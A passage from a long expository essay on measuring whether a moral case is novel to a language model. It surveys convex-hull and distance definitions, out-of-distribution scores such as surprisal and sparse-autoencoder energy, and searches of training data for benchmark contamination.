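The gaps are real but modest, and the study can't separate the effect of the hull from the effect of distance. Bonnasse-Gahot found that points inside the hull are also closer to the training set on average, so a classifier whose performance depended only on distance would show the same gaps. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a model may do better just outside the hull than in an empty region within it. The two averages also may not cover quite the same datasets, because a dataset with thousands of variables may have no test points inside the hull and therefore no inside score.

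### What happens when the nearby training examples go missing

A stronger design keeps the test questions the same and changes the training set. Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, did this for search engines, which rank passages by relevance to a query. They rejected the hull definition as uninformative in high dimensions. Instead, they counted a test query as interpolation if the training set contained at least one similar query, and as extrapolation otherwise.

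They first found that the test queries in popular search benchmarks were mostly familiar. More than 90% shared a person, place or other named thing with a training query, and over half had the same or a similar intent. One test query was "do google docs auto save", and a training query was "do google docs automatically save".

To build a fairer test, they represented each query as a vector and measured similarity by the distance between vectors. For a given set of test queries, they made two training sets of equal size, one from the queries nearest to the test queries and one that left the nearest out. They trained each kind of model on both sets and scored it on the same test queries. Because the test doesn't change, a drop in the score can't come from harder queries or from queries on which the human judges disagree.

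The models ColBERT and SPLADE interpolated about equally well, but SPLADE extrapolated much worse. When trained on 14,000 queries close to the test queries, ColBERT scored 0.597 and SPLADE 0.596 on a ranking scale from 0 to 1. When trained on more distant queries, ColBERT scored 0.585 and SPLADE 0.488. A conventional keyword method scored about the same in both conditions, as expected, since it barely depends on training queries.

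Zhan and colleagues then asked whether these scores predicted performance elsewhere. They trained 48 models, 24 on nearby queries and 24 on distant ones, and tested them all on 14 other datasets. For nine of the datasets, the extrapolation score was the better predictor of how models would rank. On medical questions about Covid-19, its rank correlation with performance was 0.84, against 0.54 for the interpolation score. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orderings are identical.)

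On the other five datasets, the correlations were weak, negative or higher for interpolation. Four of these define relevance in an unusual way. In two, the relevant texts are arguments or counterarguments, and in the other two they are evidence that bears on a claim. Zhan and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the poor correlations. If so, a split by similarity predicts performance on new questions of the same kind, but may not predict it when the task changes, as it does between ordinary advice questions and moral argument.

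### How many dimensions do language models use?

The experiments so far used small models, and the newest dates from 2022. Recent studies of language models have mostly measured intrinsic dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it peaks at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 numbers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) covers models whose vectors have more than 3,500 numbers. Its estimates are also orders of magnitude smaller than the vector length, and they peak in the middle layers.

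*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) found the same rise and fall in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The peak usually came near the layer where a model settled on an answer. Larger models tended to end with lower estimates, similar to what Bonnasse-Gahot saw in better image networks.

If there were about 20 dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot's account might extend to language models, since with Gaussian data a trillion training points would put nearly all new points inside the hull. But these studies' estimates of the number of dimensions are doubtful, and the studies don't provide the coordinates that a hull test needs.

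A common method, TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor with its distance to the nearest. On a surface with d dimensions and evenly scattered points, the ratio exceeds a value m with this probability:

P(ratio > m) = m^(−d)

The typical ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane, and about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The method uses the observed ratios to estimate d, the number of dimensions.

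Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that estimates of intrinsic dimension can't be tracking the true intrinsic dimension of a model's layers. Nearly every component of a network can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor, so it can flatten a surface but can't turn a line into a plane. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of both language and image models. The estimates are also far too low when the true dimension is large.

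The true dimension of text data is zero. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs are separate points, and its layers map them to other separate points. The manifold hypothesis can still be a useful idealization for language, but there is no literal surface whose dimensions a researcher could count.

Schulte and Rügamer traced the rising estimates to neighbor distances. They ran 10,000 passages through three language models, each with vectors of 4,096 numbers. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios between them toward one and raised the estimates. The vectors also grew longer from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer suggest treating the estimates as a sign of how evenly the data spread across different directions.

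A passage is farther from its nearest neighbor in a later layer than in an early one, even though it is no more novel. Measuring angles instead doesn't solve the problem, because the average similarity between unrelated passages varies by model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, it was about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia. A passage's distance to the training data is therefore informative only when compared with the distances of familiar cases in the same layer of the same model.

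### Anyone can choose the answer by choosing the map

Every definition of interpolation in a learned space depends on a map, the rule that turns each case into a point. A map that sends every text to the same point puts every new case inside the hull, at distance zero from the training data. One-hot coding gives each text its own corner, so every new text is outside the hull, and every new text that shares no tokens with the training texts is equally far from all of them. The surprise party and the insemination case are therefore equally familiar under the first map and equally new under one-hot coding.

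Neither map is a serious proposal, but reasonable maps disagree as well. Suppose the training points on a circle are at 10 and 350 degrees. If angles run from 0 to 360, the hull stretches from 10 to 350, so a point at 180 is inside and a point at 0 is outside. If angles run from −180 to 180, which is also standard, the training points are at 10 and −10, so the point at 0 is inside and the point at 180 is outside.

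Bonnasse-Gahot chose the number of dimensions in his map by checking how many preserved the network's accuracy. The same rule could mislead for moral verdicts, because a single number for how wrong each act is would probably be enough to reproduce a model's verdicts. Nearly every case would then fall between the mildest and the worst acts in the training set, and a researcher could report that the model interpolates on all moral questions. A researcher who preferred the opposite conclusion could reach it by keeping a few hundred dimensions.

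The obvious remedy is to name the model, layer, distance measure and number of neighbors before looking at the verdicts, and then count how many errors fall on the cases that come out as new. This prevents anyone from trying thirty layers and reporting only the one where distance happens to match the errors.

A researcher still needs a reason to pick one map over another. Zhan and colleagues had to decide whether to measure similarity by shared words or by vectors. They used each method to retrieve the ten training queries most similar to each test query, and three human judges rated how similar the retrieved queries were. The queries retrieved with vectors got higher ratings, so they used vectors. They made this choice before scoring any of the retrieval models in the experiment.

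### When a short distance is the mistake

Fixing the map in advance doesn't help if it comes from the model being tested and that model doesn't represent what matters morally. As an example, three stories can each be described by three features, using invented numbers where 1 means the feature is present.

| Story | Close family | Sexual act | Secrecy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A father-in-law insists on sex and hides it (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong |
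| An anonymous man donates sperm at a clinic (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | permissible |
| The insemination case (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | to be given |

Suppose model A's vectors encode only whether the people involved are close family, model B's encode all three features, and each model gives the verdict of the nearest training story. For model A, the insemination case is at distance 0 from the incest story and 1 from the anonymous donation, so model A answers "wrong". For model B, those distances are about 1.41 and 1, so model B answers "permissible".

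By the ASRM committee's standard, model A's answer is a mistake. Model B's answer is closer to the committee's, though it leaves out the wife's attitude. Measured by distance to training data, the case is completely familiar to model A and fairly new to model B. It also lies inside the hull for model A and outside it for model B. A researcher who used each model's own map would record an error on a familiar case and a success on a new one, and might conclude that novelty is harmless.

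We can call this error collapse, because the model represents two different cases as nearly the same. Real models have many more than three features, and their errors are rarely this clean, but the direction of the bias is clear. Whenever a model fails on a new case by confusing it with an old one, the new case will look familiar when measured by the model's distances. The relation between novelty and error will then look weaker than it is, or even reversed. This may have happened in Bonnasse-Gahot's poorly performing CIFAR-10 networks, where distance was sometimes unrelated to accuracy, though he doesn't test for it.

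Someone who judges novelty by the model's learned space can answer that "new" should mean new to the model. On that view, model A got a familiar case wrong because it represents what matters too crudely. This definition is coherent and may describe the mechanism correctly. But it stops counting model A's mistake as a failure on a new case, and people who ask whether models can handle new moral cases are worried about that kind of mistake.

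### Borrowing a map from somewhere else

If the tested model can't be trusted to measure which cases are alike, researchers need another measure of similarity. The simplest option is to use a different model. Researchers could use a strong model's vectors to measure how far each case is from the training texts, and then score a weaker model's verdicts. In the example, model B's vectors would show that the insemination case is new, so model A's error would count as an error on a new case.

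This works only if the second model doesn't have the same blind spot. Language models train on much of the same public text, so two models may well fail to distinguish the same cases. Using several models of different kinds would help somewhat. Researchers can also check any map directly against the examples behind the fourth requirement: Moore and Gottlieb's two stories and the surprise party moved to another day.

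Human similarity ratings are a more independent source. A panel rates how alike the two cases in each pair are in the respects that matter morally, and the ratings determine the distances. People can't rate every pair, since even 1,000 cases make 499,500 pairs and a training set contains far more texts. Zhan and colleagues used a practical version of this method, in which people rate a sample and the researcher picks the computed map that agrees best with their ratings, then applies it to the rest.

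Similarity ratings have weaknesses too. Zhan and colleagues' judges agreed only moderately on whether two search queries had a similar intent (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and moral similarity is probably harder to judge. People can also treat different cases as alike. A rater who is disgusted by the use of a father-in-law's sperm may put the insemination case next to incest, for the same reason that model A does, and may also call it wrong. If the same people supplied both the similarity ratings and the correct verdicts, reactions like this could account for part of the agreement between the two. The raters should therefore be a different group from the panel that judges the verdicts, and they should finish their ratings before the panel starts.

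An outside map measures how new a case is relative to a body of text, but not how the tested model processes the case. To study that, researchers use scores computed inside the model, some of which don't depend on distance.

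## Can a language model's own activations show that a case is new?

Engineers who deploy language models often need to flag inputs unlike those they built the system to handle, such as a recipe request sent to a bank's chatbot. They call this out-of-distribution detection and have developed scores for it. A researcher could apply four of these scores to a moral case: nearest-neighbor distance, Mahalanobis distance, surprisal and the sparse-autoencoder energy score.

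### Distance to one neighbor or to the whole cloud

To compute nearest-neighbor distance, a researcher runs a set of reference texts through the model, stores one vector for each, and measures how far the new case's vector lies from the closest ones:

d_k(x) = ‖h(x) − h_k‖

Here h(x) is the vector for the new case x, h_k is the k-th closest reference vector, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. With k = 1, one similar text is enough for a case to count as familiar. The insemination case might then count as familiar just because the reference set includes ASRM's opinion. With k = 50, it would count as familiar only if the reference set held dozens of similar texts.

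In practice the reference texts are a sample of the training set, so a case can be far from all of them and still be close to a training page that isn't in the sample.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored vectors with two summaries of them. One is their average, μ. The other is their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The distance of a new case from the cloud of reference points is

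D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes distance count for less in directions where the data vary a lot. Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, which vary independently with averages of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula becomes √(a²/4 + b²/0.25) for a point (a, b). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the center in ordinary distance, but (2, 0) scores √(4/4) = 1 and (0, 2) scores √(4/0.25) = 4. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is one standard deviation from the center, which is common, and the second is four, which is very rare.

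If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, a higher Mahalanobis distance means a lower likelihood, as *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) explains. The negative log of the probability density is half the squared distance plus a constant.

The Gaussian assumption can fail badly when the data form separate clusters. If half the reference points lie near −10 on a line and half near +10, their average is about zero. A new point at zero then gets a distance of about zero, which marks it as highly familiar even though no reference point is near it. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to sort the reference texts into classes, compute a center for each class, and take the distance to the nearest center. For moral cases, someone would have to choose the classes, perhaps family,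 medicine and money, and the scores would depend on that choice.

The method also needs many reference texts. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries and has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 reference texts.

### Surprisal, and what the metaphor studies found

Surprisal needs no stored vectors, because the model computes the probability of each token from the activations of its last layer. For a text with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

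S(x) = −Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the text's total negative log-probability, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. Longer texts have higher totals, so researchers usually take the average per token, or the exponential of that average, which they call perplexity.

Averaging surprisal over a story can hide the part that matters morally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insemination case takes 200 words with an average surprisal of 3, counting each word as one token. If the word that identifies the donor as the husband's father has a surprisal of 9 instead of 3, the average rises to 3.03. If ten other words are then misspelled, and each misspelling adds 6 to its word's surprisal, the average rises by another 0.3, ten times the increase from the donor's identity.

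Two recent studies of metaphor provide the closest measured parallel to the question of whether surprisal tracks new ideas. A new metaphor, like many new moral cases, uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way. "Attacking" an argument is a conventional metaphor, while "the arrested water shone", from a novel by A. S. Byatt, is unusual.

Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, compared surprisal in 16 language models with human ratings of novelty for 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. The ratings came from an earlier study, in which crowd workers saw four words at a time and picked the most novel and the most conventional. The smallest GPT-2 model did best, with a correlation of 0.42. Ordinary surprisal uses only the words before the target, so they also showed the models the whole sentence first with the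 target word blanked out, which raised the best correlation to 0.50.

Within each family of models, larger models did worse on this collection, though larger models usually predict text better. The opposite happened on a smaller set in which linguists had placed each of 104 words at the end of two sentences, once as a conventional metaphor and once as a novel one. Momen and colleagues measured how well surprisal separated the two kinds by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel example has higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the smaller set, the AUC was 0.64 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.75 for the largest Qwen model.

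Word frequency probably explains much of the difference. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, returned to the 15,155 words and found that a word's rarity in general English predicted its novelty rating better than surprisal did in any of the eight models they tried, with a rank correlation of 0.66. They also followed the smallest model through 154 stages of training. Its surprisal predicted the ratings best after only 128 training steps, when the correlation was 0.62. At that point surprisal's correlation with word rarity in the training text was 0.95, so the model had apparently learned little except which words are common. With further training, the correlation between surprisal and novelty settled at 0.45.

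A moral case with high surprisal may therefore just contain rare words, such as "insemination" or "gamete". The results on the 104-word set are more encouraging, because each word appears in both a conventional and a novel use, and surprisal still separated the two uses moderately well. But text can be unexpected without containing a new idea. Momen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pedinotti and co-authors in which the BERT language model gave novel metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones, but did not clearly distinguish them from nonsense. A confused account of the surprise party could have higher surprisal than a clear account of the insemination case.

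### How a sparse autoencoder works

The fourth score comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network used to break a model's activations into parts. A single number in an activation vector usually has no clear meaning, because models seem to store many more concepts than they have coordinates, with each concept represented as a direction spread over many coordinates. The autoencoder is trained to recover those directions.

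Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoders squeezed a vector through a narrow bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder expands it instead. The one that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used for the model Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536, which researchers call features. For an activation vector x, the network computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Dz

W, b and D are numbers that the network learns. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and x̂, the reconstruction, is the sum of those directions multiplied by the strengths of their features. Training minimizes

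‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the network to reconstruct each vector from only a few of them.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the vector (3, 4) by using the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7, or by using only the third with strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is lower for the second option. The autoencoder can't reconstruct the vector (4, −1) exactly, because no combination of positive strengths produces a negative second coordinate. The closest reconstruction is (4, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1.

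An input unlike the training data can therefore show up in two ways: it may need unusual features, or the autoencoder may reconstruct it badly. Suresh and colleagues combine both signals in their energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

In this formula, s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the share of that data on which feature i was active. A feature active 1% of the time gets a weight of log 99, or about 4.6. A feature active half the time gets zero, and one active 90% of the time gets about −2.2 and lowers the score. Rare features raise the score much as rare words raise surprisal.

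### Typos in stories and exam questions

To be sure which texts were out-of-distribution, Suresh and colleagues first trained a small model on data they controlled. They used a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that presumably contain no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens. The researchers then added typos to new stories by swapping neighboring letters, replacing a letter with one near it on the keyboard, or changing capitalization.

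The number of different features active over a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active than in the clean version. The average energy score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 for text with typos in half the words.

They next tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though it appeared to detect the typos in most of its reasoning traces. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, so the typos caused the drops. In Llama, more features became active as the share of misspelled words rose.

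Some of Llama's drop in accuracy may have occurred because typos kept it from recognizing questions it had memorized. On a version of MMLU that excludes questions models may have met in training, its accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 53.7% to 46.3%, with typos in 75% of the words. This was about half the drop on the original benchmark with typos in only 5% of the words. Suresh and colleagues conclude that memorization can't explain the whole effect, since accuracy still fell.

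The evidence that extra features cause the errors is weaker. In another test, Llama answered questions about written passages with 60.0% exact-match accuracy, and questions about automatic transcripts of the same passages read aloud with 49.5%. Suresh and colleagues then trained small additions to the model that moved its features on transcripts toward their average on clean text, and accuracy on the transcripts rose to 58.3%. But accuracy on the written passages also rose, to 67.9%, so part of the gain probably came from training on the task.

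### The scores often disagree

Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with Mahalanobis distance and entropy on the TinyStories model. Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. The table gives each measure's AUC for distinguishing stories with typos from clean ones.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.82 | 1.00 |
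| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The first two scores detect heavy damage almost perfectly and light damage fairly well. When 20% of the words had typos, the three scores were nearly unrelated, with correlations between -0.09 and 0.09 for every pair. When 80% did, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.66. So when the difference from the training data is subtle, as it would be for most moral cases, a case may rank among the newest on one score and among the most familiar on another.

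The result also depends on the kind of difference a researcher is looking for. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models to recognize requests outside a chosen subject area. They recorded the ten strongest features at each layer for familiar texts and learned which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer. They then gave high unfamiliarity scores to texts with improbable sequences of features. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 when the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones were film reviews or other very different material.

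The AUC was much lower on CLINC150, at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. CLINC150 is a collection of short requests to a digital assistant that covers 150 purposes, along with requests that fit none of them. The requests that fit none look like the others and differ only in what the person wants. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features are coarser than the 150 purposes, so different requests activate overlapping sets of features. This is a form of the collapse described in the previous section.

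For comparison they used a method based on surprisal. A researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on familiar texts, and scores each new text by how much more surprising it is to the copy than to the original:

L(x) = S_tuned(x) − S_original(x)

A rare word raises both terms, so much of the frequency problem should cancel out. This score reached 0.87 and 0.85 on CLINC150, better than the feature method, but it did worse than the feature method at telling one category of news from another. Some apparent mistakes in the news test were really problems with the labels. When business news was the familiar category, the science and technology articles that looked most familiar were mostly about company earnings. A researcher who labels moral cases as new or familiar by topic could run into the same problem.

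### Do the scores meet the four requirements?

All four scores can sort cases into new and familiar ones once a researcher picks a threshold. Suresh and colleagues tried a threshold of two standard deviations above the average energy score of the training text. It flagged 99.8% of stories with typos in 80% of the words and passed 97.7% of clean stories. They note that the best threshold depends on how the new text differs from the training text and by how much, so one tuned on typos may be wrong for moral cases.

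The scores can also be computed before anyone sees a verdict, because none of them uses the model's answer. But distances and the energy score require the model's activations, and surprisal requires its token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Suresh and colleagues could measure GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy but not its features. Even with an open model, the reference data may not be the training data. The company Goodfire trained the autoencoder for Llama on a collection of chatbot conversations, so its energy score measures how unusual a text is compared with those chats. A situation common in novels but rare in chats would look new.

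It is unknown whether the scores predict worse moral verdicts. A search of arXiv, where most of this research appears, found no study that used any of them to measure how new a moral case is to a model, and so none that compared new and familiar cases on which people disagree equally. The typo experiments don't answer the question, because they show that accuracy falls as the average score rises, but not that the questions with the highest scores are the ones a model gets wrong.

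Some studies apply the same mathematics to morally loaded material for other purposes. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses squared Mahalanobis distance to compare models' answers on a moral questionnaire with those of 1,282 Norwegians, which measures how unusual a model's values are. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a variant of Mahalanobis distance that separated harmful requests from ordinary helpful ones better than the standard version did, in every layer and at every model size tested. The reference texts were the helpful requests, so a request for help with a burglary is far from them even though burglary is a familiar topic to a model trained on crime novels.

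*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a new case. It tests whether a model represents a conflict between two moral concerns, such as care and authority, as a mixture of the two or as something qualitatively new. Using 300 generated dilemmas, it finds the direction in the model's activations that separates each type of dilemma from neutral text, then measures how much of that direction lies in the plane spanned by the directions for the two concerns. But the method works on types of dilemma, with 20 examples of each, so it doesn't score individual cases.

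The scores do worst on the fourth requirement, that novelty should respond to moral differences and not to wording. Typos and changes of style raise the energy score without changing the morality of a story. Passages from Shakespeare had an average energy score of 600.4 on the TinyStories model, higher than stories with typos in half their words. The surprise party written in Elizabethan English would probably count as a newer case than the insemination case in plain modern prose. Surprisal has a similar bias toward form. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compared the perplexity of sentences with the ratings that Qwen2.5-7B gave them. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.59 with ratings of how grammatical the sentences were, but only −0.15 with ratings of how moral they were.

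A score that responds to wording could still predict some bad verdicts, because wording affects verdicts too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested models on a published insider-trading scenario, using nine classes of rewording that left the moral question unchanged. In the four models that engaged with the scenario, the rate of violations varied greatly with the wording. A high energy score might well predict failures like these, but a researcher would be wrong to treat them as failures on new moral cases, because they would come from unfamiliar phrasing.

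The opposite error is to miss a new situation because its words are ordinary. The second term of the energy score adds up the features separately, regardless of which ones occur together. If a model has common features for fathers-in-law, sperm donation and consent, they contribute the same amount to the score for the insemination case as they would across three separate stories. The reconstruction error might still rise, but nobody has checked. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how coordinates vary together, but only in pairs, and this helps only if the model's vectors represent the moral features.

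Researchers could check for these errors before using a score on moral cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains instructions for making small edits to a dilemma, such as removing one inessential sentence or changing the weather or the time of day, that leave the relationships, intentions and outcomes unchanged. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) swaps the phrasing around moral, normative and neutral content to test whether sparse-autoencoder features respond to the content or to the phrasing. A usable score should barely change under such edits but differ a lot between Moore and Gottlieb's two stories. Even then, it would only show that a case is unusual to the model, not whether the training data included something similar. Researchers can sometimes check that by searching the training text.

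## Can novelty be checked against the training text?

The most direct way to find out whether a case is new to a model is to search the model's training text for it. Unlike surprisal and the other scores computed inside a model, this check doesn't require running the model, but it does require the text, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, including Dolma, a large pretraining collection.

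### Searching for the words

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. A suffix array lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

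*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches an OLMo model's answers against all of its training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, this covers about 3.2 billion documents, including the preference data from the end of training. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document need not have caused the answer.

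A researcher can look for test questions in the same way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and searched web data for 24 popular test sets. They cut each question into 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and computed

η = (pieces that occur in the corpus) / (all pieces)

They call a question clean if η is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in five of the test sets. MMLU and GPQA contain exam questions, AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, Social IQa asks about everyday social situations, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension.

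| Test set | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM (text to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Next crawl searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Social IQa | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |

GPQA and AIME 2024 are missing from the two older collections, which end before either test existed, but some questions from both tests appear in the 2025 crawls. Xu and colleagues found that test questions reach the web through quizzes that copy them and through papers and blogs that print them as examples. A search of one crawl is weak evidence about another, since the share of dirty SQuAD questions was 2.7% in one crawl and 33% in the next.

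Exact search misses rewordings. Fifty characters is about nine English words, so changing every eighth word of the surprise-party story would leave hardly any fifty-character piece intact, and the story would count as clean. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports the same weakness when OLMoTrace is used on computer code. When someone renames the variables in a copied program, only short fragments still match, and many other programs contain those fragments too. After the renaming, the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens dropped well down the list of results. Renaming the characters in a moral story would probably have a similar effect.

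### Searching for the meaning

To search by meaning, researchers use sentence embeddings, the vectors that a separate model computes for whole passages. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ from a test question in wording but from which a model could learn to solve it. They embedded all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, used similarity to find candidates, and had a language model judge whether a sample of the candidates were real duplicates. The share judged to be real duplicates ranged from near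 zero at the lowest similarities to between 60% and 85% at similarities above 0.8.

Researchers found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would make many familiar problems look new.

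Olmo 3's developers had already tried to remove test questions by searching for matching text, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. They concentrated on a late stage of training because earlier research suggested that models memorize most near the end. Spiesberger and colleagues ran this filter and several others on the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. They also found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word in the reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

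Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 further on them. Before this training, the model solved 66% of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. After training on reworded duplicates of half the problems, it solved 86% to 88% of that half. It did equally well on the other half, even though the added training data contained no duplicates of those problems. Training on the corpus texts most similar to MuSR, none of which were duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%. On another benchmark, ZebraLogic, training on reworded duplicates did not help.

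A test case can therefore be missing from the training data and still be easier because the data include other cases with the same structure. The study didn't test whether moral cases work like MuSR, but if they do, a few similar dilemmas about other subjects might prepare a model for the insemination case better than a hundred news stories about sperm donation.

### How similar is unseen human writing?

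A similarity score, like a distance inside a model, means little without a comparison. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, dealt with this by using human writing as a baseline. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public pretraining data, and scored the models' own outputs instead of test cases. Their method had three steps:

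1. They cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens, embedded them all, and retrieved the 100 passages closest to each output.
2. They cut the output into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. A more precise model compared each chunk with those 100 passages, and they kept the highest similarity.
3. They did the same with human writing that was not in the corpus, and divided the scores of the models' chunks by the median human score for chunks of the same length.

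A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as unseen human writing is, and a lower result means it is more novel. Davydov and colleagues needed this comparison because the raw scores of unseen human texts also varied with length and subject.

The models' outputs were more novel when they continued a 1,000-token passage from a human document, with SmolLM scoring about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without context, both stayed closer to their training data, though longer chunks were generally more novel than short ones. A long, detailed moral dilemma may therefore look newer than a one-sentence version of the same case unless the researcher compares each with human texts of its own length.

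The result also depends on the baseline. Davydov and colleagues replaced the human answers for one test with other approved answers, and two of the models swapped places, though the main comparisons held. The baseline for free writing was Reddit posts and scientific papers. The training corpus includes a large web crawl that could contain copies of some of them, and those copies would make the models look more novel than they are. Nonsense also scores as novel under this method, so on some tests the researchers scored only correct answers.

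The same procedure could score a moral case. The researcher would search for the insemination case and use other dilemmas of similar length, written after the corpus was collected, as the baseline. A score near 1 would mean the case is only as new as the baseline dilemmas, and a score well below 1 would mean it is unusual. Embedding the SmolLM corpora took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, but each search after that takes little compute.

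### What an empty sample rules out

Because embedding a corpus is expensive, researchers may search only a sample. Suppose that a share p of the documents in a corpus match a test case. If a researcher draws n documents at random, the chance that none of them matches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a sample of 100,000 documents contains no match, the upper bound on the match rate is 3 in 100,000. OLMo 2's pretraining set has about three billion documents, so it could contain 90,000 matches even though the sample contained none.

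Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in their 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The full data could still contain almost 300. If it contained 298, the sample would have about a 5% chance of missing them all (0.99^298 ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the search recognizes every duplicate in the sample. Their automatic judge missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate, and if the search missed MuSR duplicates at the same rate, the upper limit would rise to about 430.

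Larger samples improve the bound slowly. If a search finds no matches, it has to cover about 26% of the corpus to give 95% confidence that there are fewer than ten, and 95% of the corpus to give the same confidence that there are none.

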